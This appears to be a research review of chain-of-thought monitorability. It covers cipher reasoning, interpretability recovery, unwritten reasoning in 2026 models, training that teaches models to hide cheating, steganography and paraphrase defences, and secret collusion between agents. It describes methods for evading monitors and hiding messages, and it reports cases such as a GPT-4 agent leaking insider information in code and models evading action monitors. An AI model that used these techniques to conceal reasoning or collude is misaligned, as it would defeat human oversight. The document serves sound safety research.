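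Models tend to be best at the ciphers that appear most often in public text, so a monitor trained on similar text can probably read them too. A rare cipher would hide more from the monitor, but the model would also reason less well in it. Developers can try to keep models weak in rare ciphers by keeping large amounts of ciphered text out of training data. Overseers have less protection if the monitor is much less capable than the model it watches, because the stronger model may reason well in ciphers that the monitor can barely read.

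The slow improvement with fine-tuning also makes it less likely that a model would become fluent in an obscure cipher by accident. But it doesn't show what would happen under reinforcement learning, where a model can discover its own way of writing instead of copying a cipher that researchers chose.

### Whether the result holds for 2026 models

*All Code, No Thought* tested models that are now more than a year old, and the 2026 evidence is only indirectly relevant to its result. Much of that evidence concerns controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought contains or how it is written. An instruction to reason in cipher is an extreme case because it applies to every word.

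In March 2026, OpenAI reported that several leading models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about their reasoning. Larger models had somewhat more control over it, though the advantage tapered off with size. Control fell quickly with more training after pretraining and with more time spent thinking about a problem. OpenAI saw these results as good news because a model that cannot follow an open instruction about its reasoning may also be unable to disguise it.

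That inference has since weakened. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) identified limitations in controllability tests and warned that low scores could make people too confident that a model is safe, although its experiments did not show any model deliberately evading a monitor. OpenAI's November finding that reinforcement learning can increase control is also hard to reconcile with its March finding that control fell with further training. Perhaps the effect depends on the kind of training as well as the amount.

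UK AISI's tests of new models, which the institute summarised in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), also suggest that models are gaining more control over their reasoning. Researchers asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix or ifeng in English). The models were following explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they would do this in ordinary use. Leaving out a topic is also much easier than writing every sentence in cipher.

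*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent analysis of the model that OpenAI began to release in September 2026, offers a closer comparison with ciphers. "No-CoT" means that the model answers immediately, without a chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra scored 92 percent on reading hidden messages and 75 percent on writing them, while GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 92 and 74 percent. The two tests may not be equally hard, so the gap between the scores is weak evidence by itself that the models read hidden messages better than they write them. The small change in the writing score is more informative, because Astra was far better than GPT-5.5 at many other tasks in the same set.

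These results suggest that models still find it harder to write in cipher than to read it. They are weak evidence that a 2026 model would do as badly in rare ciphers as the 2025 models did, because models have become better at controlling their written reasoning, and a test of short hidden messages doesn't measure how large the remaining handicap is.

### Recovering ciphered reasoning from inside a model

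If a model did reason fluently in a cipher that its monitor could not read, overseers might still recover the content by white-box inspection. In December 2025, Fang, a researcher at Goodfire, and Marks, of Anthropic, tested whether someone who did not know the cipher could reconstruct a model's reasoning from its internal activity alone.

The researchers first needed a model that reasoned in cipher. They collected a language model's English responses to a large set of user questions, converted the reasoning into ROT-13 and left the final answers in English. They then fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, which DeepSeek had trained to reason, on about 85,500 of these examples. The resulting model reasoned in ROT-13 and answered in English.

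They then gave it 50 questions that required two intermediate facts. One was to name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. To reach Sacramento, the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. It answered 72 percent of the questions correctly. When the researchers converted its reasoning back into English, they found the right person in 73.5 percent of the transcripts and the right state in 83.7 percent, allowing for small misspellings. Misspellings in the cipher were common but did not seem to reduce accuracy.

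The main tool was the logit lens. A language model normally turns its internal numbers into a probability for every possible token only after the last layer. The logit lens applies that final conversion at an earlier layer, which shows which token would be most probable if the model stopped there. In this model's middle-to-late layers, the most probable token was often the English word that the model was about to write in ROT-13. The match was best around layer 58 of 80. The model seems to have still been working largely in English and converting the words into cipher near the last layer.

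Fang and Marks used this to build an automatic translator:

1. They recorded the model's internal activity while it wrote its ciphered reasoning.
2. They used the logit lens to pick a likely word at each position and dropped repeated words.
3. A small language model turned the resulting fragments into a readable paragraph.
4. A larger language model compared the paragraph with the true English reasoning and scored the similarity from 0 to 10.

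One question asked for the capital of the state where the US president in 1905 was born. At layer 40, the logit lens produced mostly unrelated fragments, with an occasional "Roosevelt". At layer 58, after the researchers discarded words that the model favoured only weakly, the fragments showed the whole line of reasoning: the president was Roosevelt, he was born in New York City, and the state's capital was Albany, not its largest city. They also showed the model's decision to double-check.

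Discarding the weak guesses raised the similarity scores substantially, but averaging over several neighbouring layers made little difference. The method recovered the gist of the reasoning but not an exact transcript. The third step also leaves some doubt about how much of the final paragraph came from the model's internal activity, because a language model given "Roosevelt", "born" and "Albany" can guess most of the missing words. To check the scoring, Fang and Marks compared their results with those for raw ciphered text and for mismatched pairs of transcripts. The mismatched pairs were a fairly demanding comparison because all 50 questions had nearly the same form, so their transcripts would have shared a lot of wording.

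The researchers also tried probes for particular concepts. They recorded the model's internal activity in response to a plain English name, such as "Sally Ride", and looked for similar activity during the ciphered reasoning. The similarity peaked near the points where the ciphered text mentioned that person. An overseer could use such a probe to search for a worrying subject without translating everything, but would have to know the subject in advance.

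ROT-13 is an easy case, partly because each ciphered word corresponds to exactly one English word, in the same order. The model had also learned to reason in English first and was then only lightly fine-tuned on converted English, which Fang and Marks acknowledge may have left its middle layers much as they were. If ciphered reasoning arose on its own, they would expect reinforcement learning to be the cause. The result might not map neatly onto English or any other language, in which case the logit lens would not recover English words.

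A short program can decode ROT-13, so an overseer would not need any of this for that cipher. The experiment is useful because the researchers could check every translation against the correct decoding. With a cipher that nobody could read, overseers would have to judge a translation by whether it predicted what the model did next.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

A model that can solve a problem internally doesn't need to write its reasoning in cipher. UK AISI measured this ability with maths problems, rating each by how long a strong contest student would take to solve it. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes. The models the institute had tested earlier could solve problems rated at about 6 minutes at most, according to 凤凰网. Both figures are estimates of how hard the problems were, and GPT-6 Astra answered almost immediately.

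*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks, with 37 sets of test questions that include maths, programming, puzzles and language problems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes to do it, at which the model succeeds half the time. The best guess for Astra is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Earlier in 2026, the same researchers had forecast in *Think Fast* that the figure might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

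The improvement was uneven:

| Accuracy without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Looking up a chain of linked items | 63% | 100% |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Kenken (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The chain of linked items matters most for oversight because it involves the kind of sequential work that was expected to require a chain of thought. Each lookup depends on the previous one, so the model has to do them in order. Astra followed chains of up to ten links without an error.

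The estimate of 15 to 40 minutes is much less reliable than these scores. Astra got at least 98 percent on 10 of the test sets, which left too few hard questions to show the limit of its ability. Fitting a curve to the 31 short-answer sets gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with an uncertainty range that had almost no upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary test sets, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. One reader objected that the data did not justify the assumption. The researchers replied that Astra already did badly on some much shorter puzzles, and that even a few very long test sets would have lowered the estimate.

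Other methods give lower estimates. Leaving out the test sets that Astra had mastered put the horizon at about 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it ignores the model's best results. Requiring an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent reduced the 19-minute estimate to a minute and a half. That lower figure matters for a model that would have to get a plan right the first time. The increase is still hard to dispute, because the table doesn't depend on assumptions about hypothetical tests and UK AISI found a similar jump with its own maths problems.

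Meaningless text can also improve a model's answers. When the researchers added 500 filler tokens to a competition maths question, Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points. The filler contained no reasoning, so a monitor would learn nothing from reading it. It can still help because a model performs calculations at every token it reads, and later tokens can use the results. Information can pass only from earlier layers to later ones, so filler lets a model do more calculations in parallel but doesn't extend the longest sequence of steps it can complete.

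### Why models are getting better at it

OpenAI's November study, by Wang and colleagues, links unwritten reasoning to the most basic measure of progress in language models. Perplexity expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token:

```
perplexity = 2^(average surprise per token, in bits)
```

A model with an average surprise of 3 bits per token has a perplexity of 8, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity during pretraining because models that predict text better are usually better at other tasks too. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reasoned better without a chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between the two.

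If this relationship holds, developers cannot easily avoid the problem by changing one step of training. The ability would grow along with general competence.

How much a model can reason without writing also depends on its design. draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a model that sends its internal numbers through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Each extra loop lets the model do a longer sequence of calculations without writing anything. The argument that hard problems force a model to use its chain of thought would still apply, but only to harder problems.

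When OpenAI released Astra, it acknowledged that the model's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of previous models, according to company documentation quoted by the technology news site The Stack. Tomek Korbak, then a member of OpenAI's technical staff, responded that monitoring reasoning text was central to the company's protection against misaligned models and had no good substitute.

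### Whether a capable model needs a cipher

If a model can solve a problem internally, a cipher would be a poor way to hide its reasoning, because it lowers the model's accuracy and produces text that even a simple monitor can flag as unreadable. Leaving the reasoning unwritten avoids both problems. The model gives the monitor only a short answer, as an honest model would for an easy question, or an ordinary explanation that doesn't reveal how it reached the answer.

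As models get better at reasoning without writing, it also becomes harder to test whether they can reason in cipher. If a model solves a maths problem after writing a page of ciphered text, researchers need to know whether it used the text. GPT-6 Astra can solve 77 percent of the competition problems in the table without writing anything, so it could fill the page with ciphered nonsense and still score well. Anyone who repeated *All Code, No Thought* with a model like this would need much harder problems, and would have to compare each score with the model's score when it writes nothing.

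A cipher could still help a model with work that takes more reasoning than it can do without writing. Readers of the Astra estimate disagreed about how much harm a model could plan with unwritten reasoning alone. One argued that even 4 minutes of human-equivalent thought would be enough to consider escaping and pick harmless-looking ways to investigate it, and that an agent on a long task could repeat such thoughts any number of times. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes would not be enough to plan a major operation or evade good monitors if the company was competent and the measurements reflected the model's true ability. This second reader doubted both conditions and found the trend extremely concerning.

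The disagreement depends partly on what an agent can carry from one step to the next. Many short thoughts add up to a long plan only if each can build on the last. Over a long task, the agent usually has to leave something in its text, notes or files to make that possible, and an overseer might find it. But the agent could write down a conclusion without the reasoning behind it, and a note such as "Check the network settings" would look unremarkable whatever led to it.

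The tests of Astra also give some idea of how much overseers would lose if they could not read a model's reasoning. In one test, Astra had to spot sabotage in records of other agents' work. With a false alarm rate of about 1.5 percent, it caught 99 percent of the sabotage when it could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, but only 54 percent when it could see just the actions. GPT-5.5 did about equally well, with 99 and 56 percent, so using a more capable model as the monitor did not make up for the missing reasoning.

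UK AISI's results are consistent with this. When researchers told models to break out of weak simulated environments, recent models evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did, although the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The institute therefore considers monitoring still useful where misbehaviour is hard to disguise or takes a lot of reasoning, but it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI also found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching. This does not prove that the agents were hiding anything, but it gives the monitor less text to check.

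Like white-box inspection, monitoring actions does not depend on written reasoning, but it shows only what an agent does. White-box inspection might also show what the agent was thinking. In principle, the tools that Fang and Marks used could detect reasoning that a model never wrote down. They would be harder to validate in that case, because researchers would have no true transcript to compare with the translation. Researchers could set problems with known intermediate answers, as Fang and Marks did with people and states, and look for those answers in the model's internal activity. Success would show that the tool could find facts its users already expected, but not that it could discover an unexpected plan.

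In the meantime, overseers need to know how much each new model can do without writing out its reasoning. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how this ability changes with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, helped write the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report how well their models can be monitored, and that he has since warned against a race toward models that can't be. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers report this information to the EU's AI Office.

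## Training experiments that hid reasoning in ordinary text

In the cipher tests, researchers chose the cipher and told or trained models to use it. Concealment that arose as a side effect of ordinary training would be harder to catch, because nobody would be looking for it. Experiments since 2023 show how ordinary training could produce it, and OpenAI cites its own results as the reason for a rule about how it trains its models.

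### Why training can favour concealment

A developer who finds a model planning to cheat in its chain of thought may be tempted to make such plans costly. Each attempt at a task then earns:

```
reward = score for the answer − penalty for what the reasoning contains
```

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gets it right 98 percent of the time if it reasons and half the time if it guesses. A right answer earns 1 point, and a monitor deducts 0.6 points for forbidden wording.

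| What the model writes | Average score | Penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning in forbidden words | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| No reasoning, only a guess | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The same reasoning in words the monitor doesn't flag | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |

If cheating earns the model more reward than honest work, the model earns the most by cheating without mentioning it, though the developer probably hoped that it would stop cheating as well.

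A model can learn to hide its reasoning without understanding the monitor or wanting to deceive anyone. Its wording varies by chance between attempts, and training strengthens whatever wording came before a high reward. Training can strengthen hidden reasoning only if it appears in some attempt, which is less likely because human writing contains very little of it for a model to imitate. But *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) points out that systems that learn from their own attempts can go beyond their examples, as the Go program AlphaGo did.

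They also cite a 2017 case in which a model learned to hide information without anyone asking it to. CycleGAN, an image model, turned one kind of picture into another and back again. Its training rewarded it for recovering the original accurately, and it learned to hide details of the original in the converted picture, too faintly for people to notice.

### A hidden step in a political question

Roger and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested whether a language model could benefit from writing out its reasoning in a form readers would not recognise. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo political questions with a short biography of the user, and trained it to choose the answer the user would agree with. The biography gave the user's year of birth and said whether they had liked the president elected when they were a certain age, but did not state their political leaning.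 The model had to work out which election this was, recall who won and infer whether the user was liberal or conservative.

When GPT-3.5 answered directly, it matched the user's views 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. Versions that wrote out the steps could do the task, but anyone reading the steps could see that the model was working out what the user wanted to hear. Other versions learned to encode the intermediate result in the wording of an ordinary-looking answer, and they matched the user's views 80 percent of the time.

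Extra text can help a model even if it means nothing, as the later tests of GPT-6 Astra showed. To check for this effect, Roger and Greenblatt trained other models to write the same kind of text with no connection to the biography. These models did no better than those that answered directly, so the gain came from the hidden information.

Although the researchers had designed the code themselves and taught it by example, the model failed to learn it properly in two of the six training runs. The experiment showed that a model could use hidden reasoning, but not that training would lead a model to invent it. Roger and Greenblatt doubted that the models of 2023 were hiding reasoning in this way. Earlier work had found that rewording a model's reasoning on maths and logic problems made little difference to its answers. If the exact wording had carried hidden steps, rewording should have affected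 the answers more.

### How much survives a paraphrase

Rewording can also be a defence. A second model paraphrases the reasoning before the first model continues from it, which keeps the meaning but discards the original wording. To test this, Roger and Greenblatt wrote programs that hid random strings of bits in models' answers, using several methods they expected to be stronger than anything a model of the time could manage alone. GPT-3.5 Turbo then paraphrased each answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. In most of the tests, the answers came from GPT-4, a stronger model. The paraphraser has to be too weak to read the hidden message, since otherwise it might copy the message into the new version.

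The researchers expressed the result as capacity, the average number of hidden bits that get through. If a message of n bits arrives intact a fraction f of the time, and is otherwise completely scrambled, the capacity is:

```
C = n − f × log2(1/f) − (1 − f) × log2( (2^n − 1) / (1 − f) )
```

For long messages this is roughly f × n. A 30-bit message that arrived intact one time in 20 would count as about 1.2 bits, so the average can be low even when some messages arrive intact.

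Before paraphrasing, some methods hid several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. Afterwards, the capacity was almost always below 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per thousand characters. Only the methods that damaged the answers most got more than 1 bit through. In the political task, the hidden step identified one of 18 elections, which takes about 4 bits, so a paraphraser this effective would make that step unreliable, though a single yes or no might still get through. For long chains of thought, Roger and Greenblatt proposed paraphrasing at many points so that hidden content could not build up.

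On maths problems, the paraphrased answers kept almost all of GPT-4's quality advantage over GPT-3.5. On general questions, paraphrasing lowered the score by 8 percent. Paraphrasing also raised the price by about 5 percent at 2023 rates and made users wait about 50 percent longer.

Code is harder to paraphrase than prose. Even if the order of two commands seems to carry a message, a paraphraser may be unable to determine whether swapping them would break the program. This is a bigger problem now than in 2023, because agents write so much code. Roger and Greenblatt also warned that paraphrasing could fail as a defence if the best models became far more capable than the models that developers trust to paraphrase them.

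Schulz considers what happens if developers also paraphrase during training. A model that drifted into a private language would lose accuracy whenever the paraphraser failed to preserve its meaning, so training would favour clear writing. But it could also teach the model codes that survive paraphrasing. Schulz therefore suggests training without a paraphraser and adding one afterwards. If accuracy holds up, the model was probably not relying on hidden wording. If accuracy drops, the developer could train with one paraphraser and then use a very different one, in the hope that a code that survived the first would not survive the second.

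The 2-bit figure applies to the codes that Roger and Greenblatt tried. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) reports that hidden reasoning can survive standard paraphrasing in four recent open-weight models.

### Cheating that disappeared from view

When models cheat in training, their chains of thought often contain plain statements of it, such as "Let's hack". In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which tested the effect of penalising such statements. According to Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, the talk of cheating disappeared from the reasoning, but the cheating continued.

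According to Skaf and colleagues, nobody had established where the reasoning went. The model might have moved it into its internal computation, so that the written words no longer mattered. Or the words might still have expressed the plan in a form that this monitor missed but a better one might recognise. Researchers can find out which by changing the text. If the model needs particular words to reach its answer, changing those words should change the answer.

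### What replaced the banned words

Skaf and colleagues ran this test on small open-weight models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They rewarded correct answers and penalised words the reasoning would normally need. They never told the models to hide anything.

In one task, the model had to multiply large numbers and was penalized for writing multiplication in the usual ways. It kept splitting each problem into smaller multiplications but wrote the operation differently. When the researchers banned more terms, the model found another way to write it, and it did so again when the list had grown to about 70 terms.

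In the second task, the model had to track which side of a coin was up after a series of flips, without naming either side. It settled on substitutes that had no obvious connection with the banned words and got 98 percent of the answers right. The researchers then wrote the start of the model's reasoning themselves, always inserting the same substitute regardless of which side was up. The model continued from this text, and its accuracy fell to 55 or 56 percent, close to chance. When they wrote the same opening without the substitute, accuracy stayed at 98 percent. The model was therefore using the substitutes to keep track of the coin.

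In the third task, the model read stories about several people and answered questions about what each of them believed or intended. Training penalised it for using the characters' names in its reasoning. The model learned to refer to many of the characters in other ways and answered about as well as before. It also replaced names that had never appeared in its training, starting almost as soon as the penalties began. This suggests that it had learned a general habit instead of memorising a list of replacements. When names almost vanished from its reasoning, its answers got worse, and it settled on a mixture of names and replacements.

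Skaf and colleagues worry that such a habit could spread widely. If a developer penalised swearing in the chain of thought, for example, the model might also get better at avoiding other words, including ones that would reveal something dangerous. Their experiment showed a much narrower effect, with the habit spreading from one set of names to another.

### How far these results reach

The monitor in these experiments was only a list of forbidden words. Anyone who read the coin reasoning would soon have guessed what the substitutes meant, and Skaf and colleagues acknowledge that text hidden from one monitor may be obvious to a better one. Even this simple concealment was hard to produce. Only one of the three final coin runs learned a working substitution in the time allowed, and the researchers had to discourage the model from writing almost no reasoning as a way to avoid the penalty.

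Later work used a monitor that judged the reasoning instead of searching it for words. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming tasks under pressure from such a monitor. The model often wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and the monitor caught only 1.4 percent of these cheats. The researchers had selected this version of the model because it cheated often and concealed it, so the result shows how badly monitoring can fail but provides little evidence of how often it will.

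The same researchers also rewarded a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model for keeping its reasoning short, as many developers do for commercial reasons. They measured the effect with a scale from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Scott Emmons of Google DeepMind and colleagues. Another model gives each chain of thought up to 4 points for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and up to 4 for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on difficult science questions and fell less on two other sets of questions.

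That experiment didn't penalise any topic, but the reasoning still left more out as it got shorter. Of all these experiments, this one is the closest to ordinary training, and the loss was modest.

### What developers have undertaken to do

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, UK AISI and several independent groups wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025). They asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

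Korbak and colleagues did not ask for a complete ban on training the chain of thought, because they thought that shaping a model's reasoning might sometimes make the model safer. They thought a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a large gain in alignment. They also declined to say whether companies should show raw reasoning to users. Users who saw it could report problems, but the company would then be under pressure to make it look respectable.

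OpenAI has done part of what the paper asked. It introduced a set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* in December 2025, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets. The company also has a policy against grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, which it adopted because its own experiments had shown that grading could lead a model to leave out incriminating thoughts while it misbehaved.

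In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken this policy. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated check found that some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, had let the grading system see the models' reasoning. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept the policy.

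Anthropic has a similar policy and record. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to its safety report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued "refraining from training on the model's chain of thought" (Anthropic, 2025). It later reported that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that the same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two other cases. One was an error that affected less than 0.01 percent of samples for Opus 4.6. The other involved Opus 4 and seems to have happened because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid training on the chain of thought.

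Redwood estimated that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8 percent of samples were affected, the chance of missing it would be about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had at most a 1 percent chance of finding the smaller error. Redwood also noted that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on monitoring chains of thought, so protecting them had not been among the company's top priorities. In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but the praise turned out to be premature.

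Google DeepMind researchers have been prominent in this work. Eleven of them, including the company's co-founder Shane Legg, signed the July 2025 paper. But the paper represents its individual authors' views, so it does not commit Google DeepMind or any other company to a policy.

### What OpenAI's investigation could have missed

OpenAI showed its findings to Redwood Research before publishing them and added information in response to questions. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the company. Showing graders the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grades, and the models' monitorability scores stayed about the same during the affected training. The reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the news had raised.

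The remaining concern is about rare statements. The affected grader was used for 1.5 percent of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned wanting power in one in a thousand of those, and the grader marked it down only then, this would affect about 15 attempts in every million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, which appears to be a slip). The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals, while the average grade and the monitorability score hardly changed. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

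The training of a leading model is so large that even a tiny fraction of it may contain more reinforcement learning than most published experiments. OpenAI ran experiments to find out how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and they did not produce substantial changes. The reviewer found this convincing for the features OpenAI measured, but noted that a habit of rarely mentioning bad intentions might respond differently.

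### Pressure that a ban does not remove

Redwood also objects more broadly that developers could follow the policy perfectly and still train models to conceal their reasoning. The same weights produce a model's reasoning and its answers, so if training makes the answers sound agreeable, some of that may spill over into the reasoning, even if the grader never sees it. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the 2023 paraphrasing study, guesses that Anthropic's models put much less of their thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. He thinks this spillover is the main cause and the accidents matter less.

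A new model may also pick up the habit of leaving things out of its reasoning from older models, because developers train new models partly on text from older ones. The July 2025 paper describes an even less direct route. A developer reads the reasoning to find out how models cheat, fixes the tasks that allowed it, and trains again. This fixes only the cheating that the model mentioned, so the rest survives into the next round. Over many rounds, the developer could end up selecting for models that don't mention their cheating, without ever penalising the reasoning itself.

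These pressures are hard to avoid because they come from things that developers have good reasons to do. Anwar and colleagues therefore tried to repair the damage afterwards, with extra training that rewards reasoning for being informative. For each output, they compared how probable it was after the model's own reasoning with how probable it was, on average, after the reasoning from several attempts at the same task:

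```
informativeness = log2( P(output | task, its own reasoning)
                        / average P(output | task, reasoning from each attempt) )
```

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the reasoning provides 2 bits of information about what the model will do. Reasoning that would fit any output equally well provides no information. The researchers also adjusted for the length of the output.

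A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code that linked its reasoning to its outputs, which would make the problem worse. To discourage this, the researchers penalised the model when the outputs that followed from a given piece of reasoning changed, as they would if the model gave old words new meanings.

They tried the method on the programming model that had concealed its cheating:

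| Version of the model | Cheats caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Rewarded for informative reasoning only | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Same reward, with the penalty for changed meanings | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Rewarding the model for longer reasoning raised the share of cheats caught to only 3.9 percent, so length explains little of the improvement. The fully repaired model also solved more of the tasks honestly than the other versions. For the model that had learned to keep its reasoning short, the method recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability on the science questions and kept 80 percent of the reduction in length.

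This method still trains the chain of thought, which fits poorly with a policy of not training it. Anwar and colleagues argue that their method is safer than grading because it never uses a monitor's verdict, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. They acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't also learn to conceal its reasoning when it matters. In their main test of the repair, the monitor still missed more than 60 percent of the cheats.

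## Tests of secret communication between agents

A model that hides its reasoning from a monitor only has to read its own hidden text. Secret communication between two agents is harder because the receiver has to know that there is a message and how to read it, and the agents have to arrange this without alerting the overseer. Researchers have tested how well models can do this since 2024, and in 2026 several groups tested or proposed ways to detect it.

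### What secret collusion requires

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) was the first full treatment of the subject. It defines collusion as coordination between agents that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. In secret collusion, the agents coordinate by hiding messages in communication that looks innocent.

Motwani and colleagues argue that ordinary incentives could produce secret collusion without any intent to deceive. Suppose two trading agents earn 10 points by working honestly and 14 by sharing information they are supposed to keep from each other, but lose 8 points if the overseer catches them. Colluding openly earns 14 − 8 = 6 points, less than honest work. If the overseer detects secret collusion with probability p, the agents can expect 14 − 8p points, which is more than honest work earns only if p is below one half. A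 monitor could remove the incentive in this example without catching every case, but the training experiments with banned words suggest that a penalty can also teach a model to get around the monitor.

The abilities that agents need depend on how well they want to hide their messages. Agents that alter innocent text according to a simple code only have to agree on which features carry the message and how to encode and decode it. Methods with security proofs also require the agents to share a key and the setting that controls how random their word choices are, and the sender must be able to sample from its own distribution of likely text. For perfect security, the sender must also store a one-time pad and calculate both the exact probabilities of its own words and the coupling that links the message to the text.

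### What GPT-4 could do

Motwani and colleagues tested these abilities separately. Some tests asked whether two copies of a model would choose the same scheme without communicating.

| Test | GPT-4's success rate |
|---|---|
| Choosing the same simple coding scheme as a copy of itself | 56% |
| Choosing the same complex coding scheme | 16% |
| Writing the same scheme as a computer program | 22% |
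| Encoding and decoding text in Base64, a common data format | 92% |
| Encoding and decoding text in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed amount | 54% |
| Coordinating through altered text without the overseer noticing | 26% |

GPT-4 could not encrypt text with a secret key on its own, but it could with a tool for running code. It did much better than the earlier or smaller models tested, including GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. Abilities generally rose with model size, sometimes in jumps.

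In one case study, the researchers gave a GPT-4 agent inside information about a company and told it not to reveal any. The agent at first refused a user's requests for advice based on this information. Once the agent and the user shared some knowledge that the overseer supposedly lacked, the agent passed the information on in code.

Motwani and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not perform advanced steganography, and that monitoring and standard security would probably contain the risk. They also warned that the jump from earlier models to GPT-4 made continued testing essential.

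### Countermeasures and their limits

The same paper assesses several countermeasures, mainly through arguments and proofs. An overseer who knows what normal messages look like can search for unusual ones, but the undetectability theorems show that this method has limits. An overseer can also tell agents not to use steganography, which works only if they obey. According to one of the paper's theorems, training the ability away is generally intractable if the overseer does not know what the agents have in common, because there are too many possible shared secrets to train against.

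Developers could also remove descriptions of steganography from training data and restrict agents to approved tools. Motwani and colleagues consider filtering the data promising but expect it to be hard to do completely, and agents might still learn a technique during a task. Denying agents a source of random numbers would be of limited help, because a model could in principle calculate adequate substitutes from the text it receives.

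Paraphrasing can remove a signal hidden in an agent's wording, but it can miss one hidden in what the agent chooses to say or in what order. An agent that reports five equally urgent jobs can list them in 120 different orders, so the order could carry nearly 7 bits. A paraphraser that doesn't know whether the order matters has to preserve it. Paraphrasing worked well in Roger and Greenblatt's tests, but their programs had hidden the messages in individual answers to ordinary questions. Agents that divide up work make many more decisions that could hide a message.

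### What has changed since GPT-4

The 2024 success rates are now mainly of historical interest. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main obstacle for agents now appears to be agreeing on a scheme and key, more than understanding a scheme.

Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, measured how well isolated copies of newer models could coordinate. One copy received two words, one of them marked as the target, and wrote a description of each. A second copy saw the words and descriptions and had to identify the target. The researchers repeated the test with the other word as the target and counted a success only if the second copy was right both times, so random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time.

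Five of the seven models scored above 90 percent when they could signal however they liked, often by stating the answer. The researchers then told the sender to avoid signals that a typical reader would notice, and counted a description as a failure if a small checking model flagged it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 92 percent, Gemini 3 Flash scored 64 percent, and the other five models scored below 40 percent. Some did worse than guessing. This can happen because a receiver that always prefers the same word never gets both answers right, and because unfinished descriptions counted as failures.

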